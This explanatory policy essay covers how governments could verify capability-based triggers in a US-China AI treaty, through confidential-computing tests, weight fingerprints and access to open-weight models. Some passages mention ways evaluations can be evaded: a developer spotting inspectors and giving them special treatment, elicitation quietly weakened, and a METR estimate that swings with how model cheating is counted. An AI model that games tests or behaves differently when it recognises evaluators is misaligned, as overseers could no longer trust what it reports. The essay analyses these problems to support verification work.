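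*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers a related task, in which inspectors check training runs for new methods that an agreement restricts. These checks cover only monitored chips, so nothing would stop a developer from working out a new design on a small secret cluster and using it there. This gap matters less for exemptions if the developer later trains the changed model on monitored chips, but an architectural change may need very little training.

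### Testing a model across a border

A capability-based trigger would spare inspectors the search for hidden chips, as long as they know that the updated model exists. They would need:

- access to the updated model and the stored baseline, with safeguards switched off and the developer's best tools;
- tests, and rules for running them, that all parties accept;
- assurance that the model they tested is the one in use.

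A test's result can depend heavily on the rules for running it. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours or over 270, depending on how METR treated cheating. Two governments with opposite interests would each find good reasons for the number they preferred.

Access is the hardest of these to arrange, but the technology for it is further along than it is for compute. *AI Verification* (Harack 2026) describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic. They used confidential computing, a chip feature that lets parties run an agreed program on private data without showing each other the data. This hides the developer's weights from the tester and the tester's questions from the developer. The questions need protection partly because a test about biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge. Harack thinks this approach could work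 at scale today for ordinary commercial models. He doubts that it would withstand a determined attempt by the United States or China to break in, and for such cases he suggests a secure data centre on neutral ground that both sides oversee.

Inspectors could partly check that the tested model is the deployed one by comparing fingerprints of the weights. Heron's December switch to lower precision would break the match and need an explanation. The fingerprint also doesn't cover the scaffold. Inspectors could instead test the public product as ordinary customers, but Baker and colleagues warn that a dishonest developer might recognise them from their questions or internet addresses and give them special treatment. These tests also wouldn't reveal a stronger version that the company or its government uses privately.

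Some cross-border testing already happens. In 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it, and the British institute has since tested OpenAI's models with their safeguards off. So a company will let a foreign government test an unreleased model for dangerous abilities, at least if that government is a close ally. According to the commentator tomsmilton's *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, the British institute was the only government body outside the United States to get Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing.

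In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each pledged to accept embedded evaluators, outside testers who work within the company. They could watch elicitation as it happens and notice if a team stopped trying to bring out a model's full capability, which tests run from outside can't detect. So far these are only pledges, and a company that accepts testers it trusts might well refuse a team from Beijing, or its government might forbid it to admit one.

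### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models need none of these arrangements. Any government can download the old and new versions, run both on its own computers with its own secret tests, and fine-tune them to remove safeguards. It doesn't have to ask permission or reveal what it tested. Anyone who kept a copy of the baseline can check the result.

A foreign government usually can't tell how much compute an update to an open model took, because the weights don't record it. For open models, it can therefore verify capability more easily than compute, whereas the reverse is usually true.

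This puts the two main powers in unequal positions. The strongest Chinese models are mostly open and the strongest American ones are mostly closed, so American testers can already examine Moonshot's Kimi K3 as thoroughly as they like, while Chinese testers can use American flagships only as customers, if at all. China could reasonably demand better access before it accepted a capability-based trigger. But inspectors could never test every modified version of an open model, and Shavit notes that people can copy weights without a trace.

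### Why a secret national test can't be the trigger

The cyber benchmark under Executive Order 14409 is classified, so other states couldn't verify its results. If Washington announced that an update to an American model was below the threshold, Beijing couldn't check the questions, the score or the model, and would have to rely on Washington's word. Washington would be in the same position if China used a classified test. Close allies might accept taking results on trust, but rivals that needed a treaty because they didn't trust each other wouldn't.

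The American framework was also not designed for this. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that it doesn't cover Chinese developers. One source told Axios that the companies take part to stay on good terms with the government, and that "China doesn't care about that."

Each state could keep its test secret and still run it on the other's models, through confidential computing or in a neutral data centre. The states would then have to decide what to do when the two tests disagree. If either result could end an exemption, a government could invent a dangerous score to hold up a rival's company and refuse to show the evidence because the test is classified. If both tests had to agree, either government could protect its own developers by reporting that it found no danger. One solution would be to decide cases with a shared set of tests and use the secret ones only to demand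 a closer joint examination.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). Days later, after Xi Jinping visited Washington, they announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. Both sides say its purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits.

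On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for cooperation against AI's safety risks and for keeping it under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Trump told reporters that they had agreed on "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when anyone would negotiate them. It isn't clear whether the two countries' AI dialogue held a formal session in November.

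Bessent also said that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. No written statement from the talks includes that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Nothing announced so far covers licences, exemptions or inspections.

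The exchange on testing comes closest to what a treaty trigger would need. It could lead to tests that both sides accept, without giving either side access to the other's models or requiring either to reveal weights or chips.

Chip counts look harder to agree on while the United States and China are in a dispute over chips. On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips, which China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed. An honest inventory of Chinese data centres would show American officials how well their export controls were working, so Beijing has a reason to withhold one even if it has no plan to cheat on AI safety. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the dispute was unresolved after the Shenzhen meeting, and that the presidents expect to meet again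 at the G20 summit in Miami in December.
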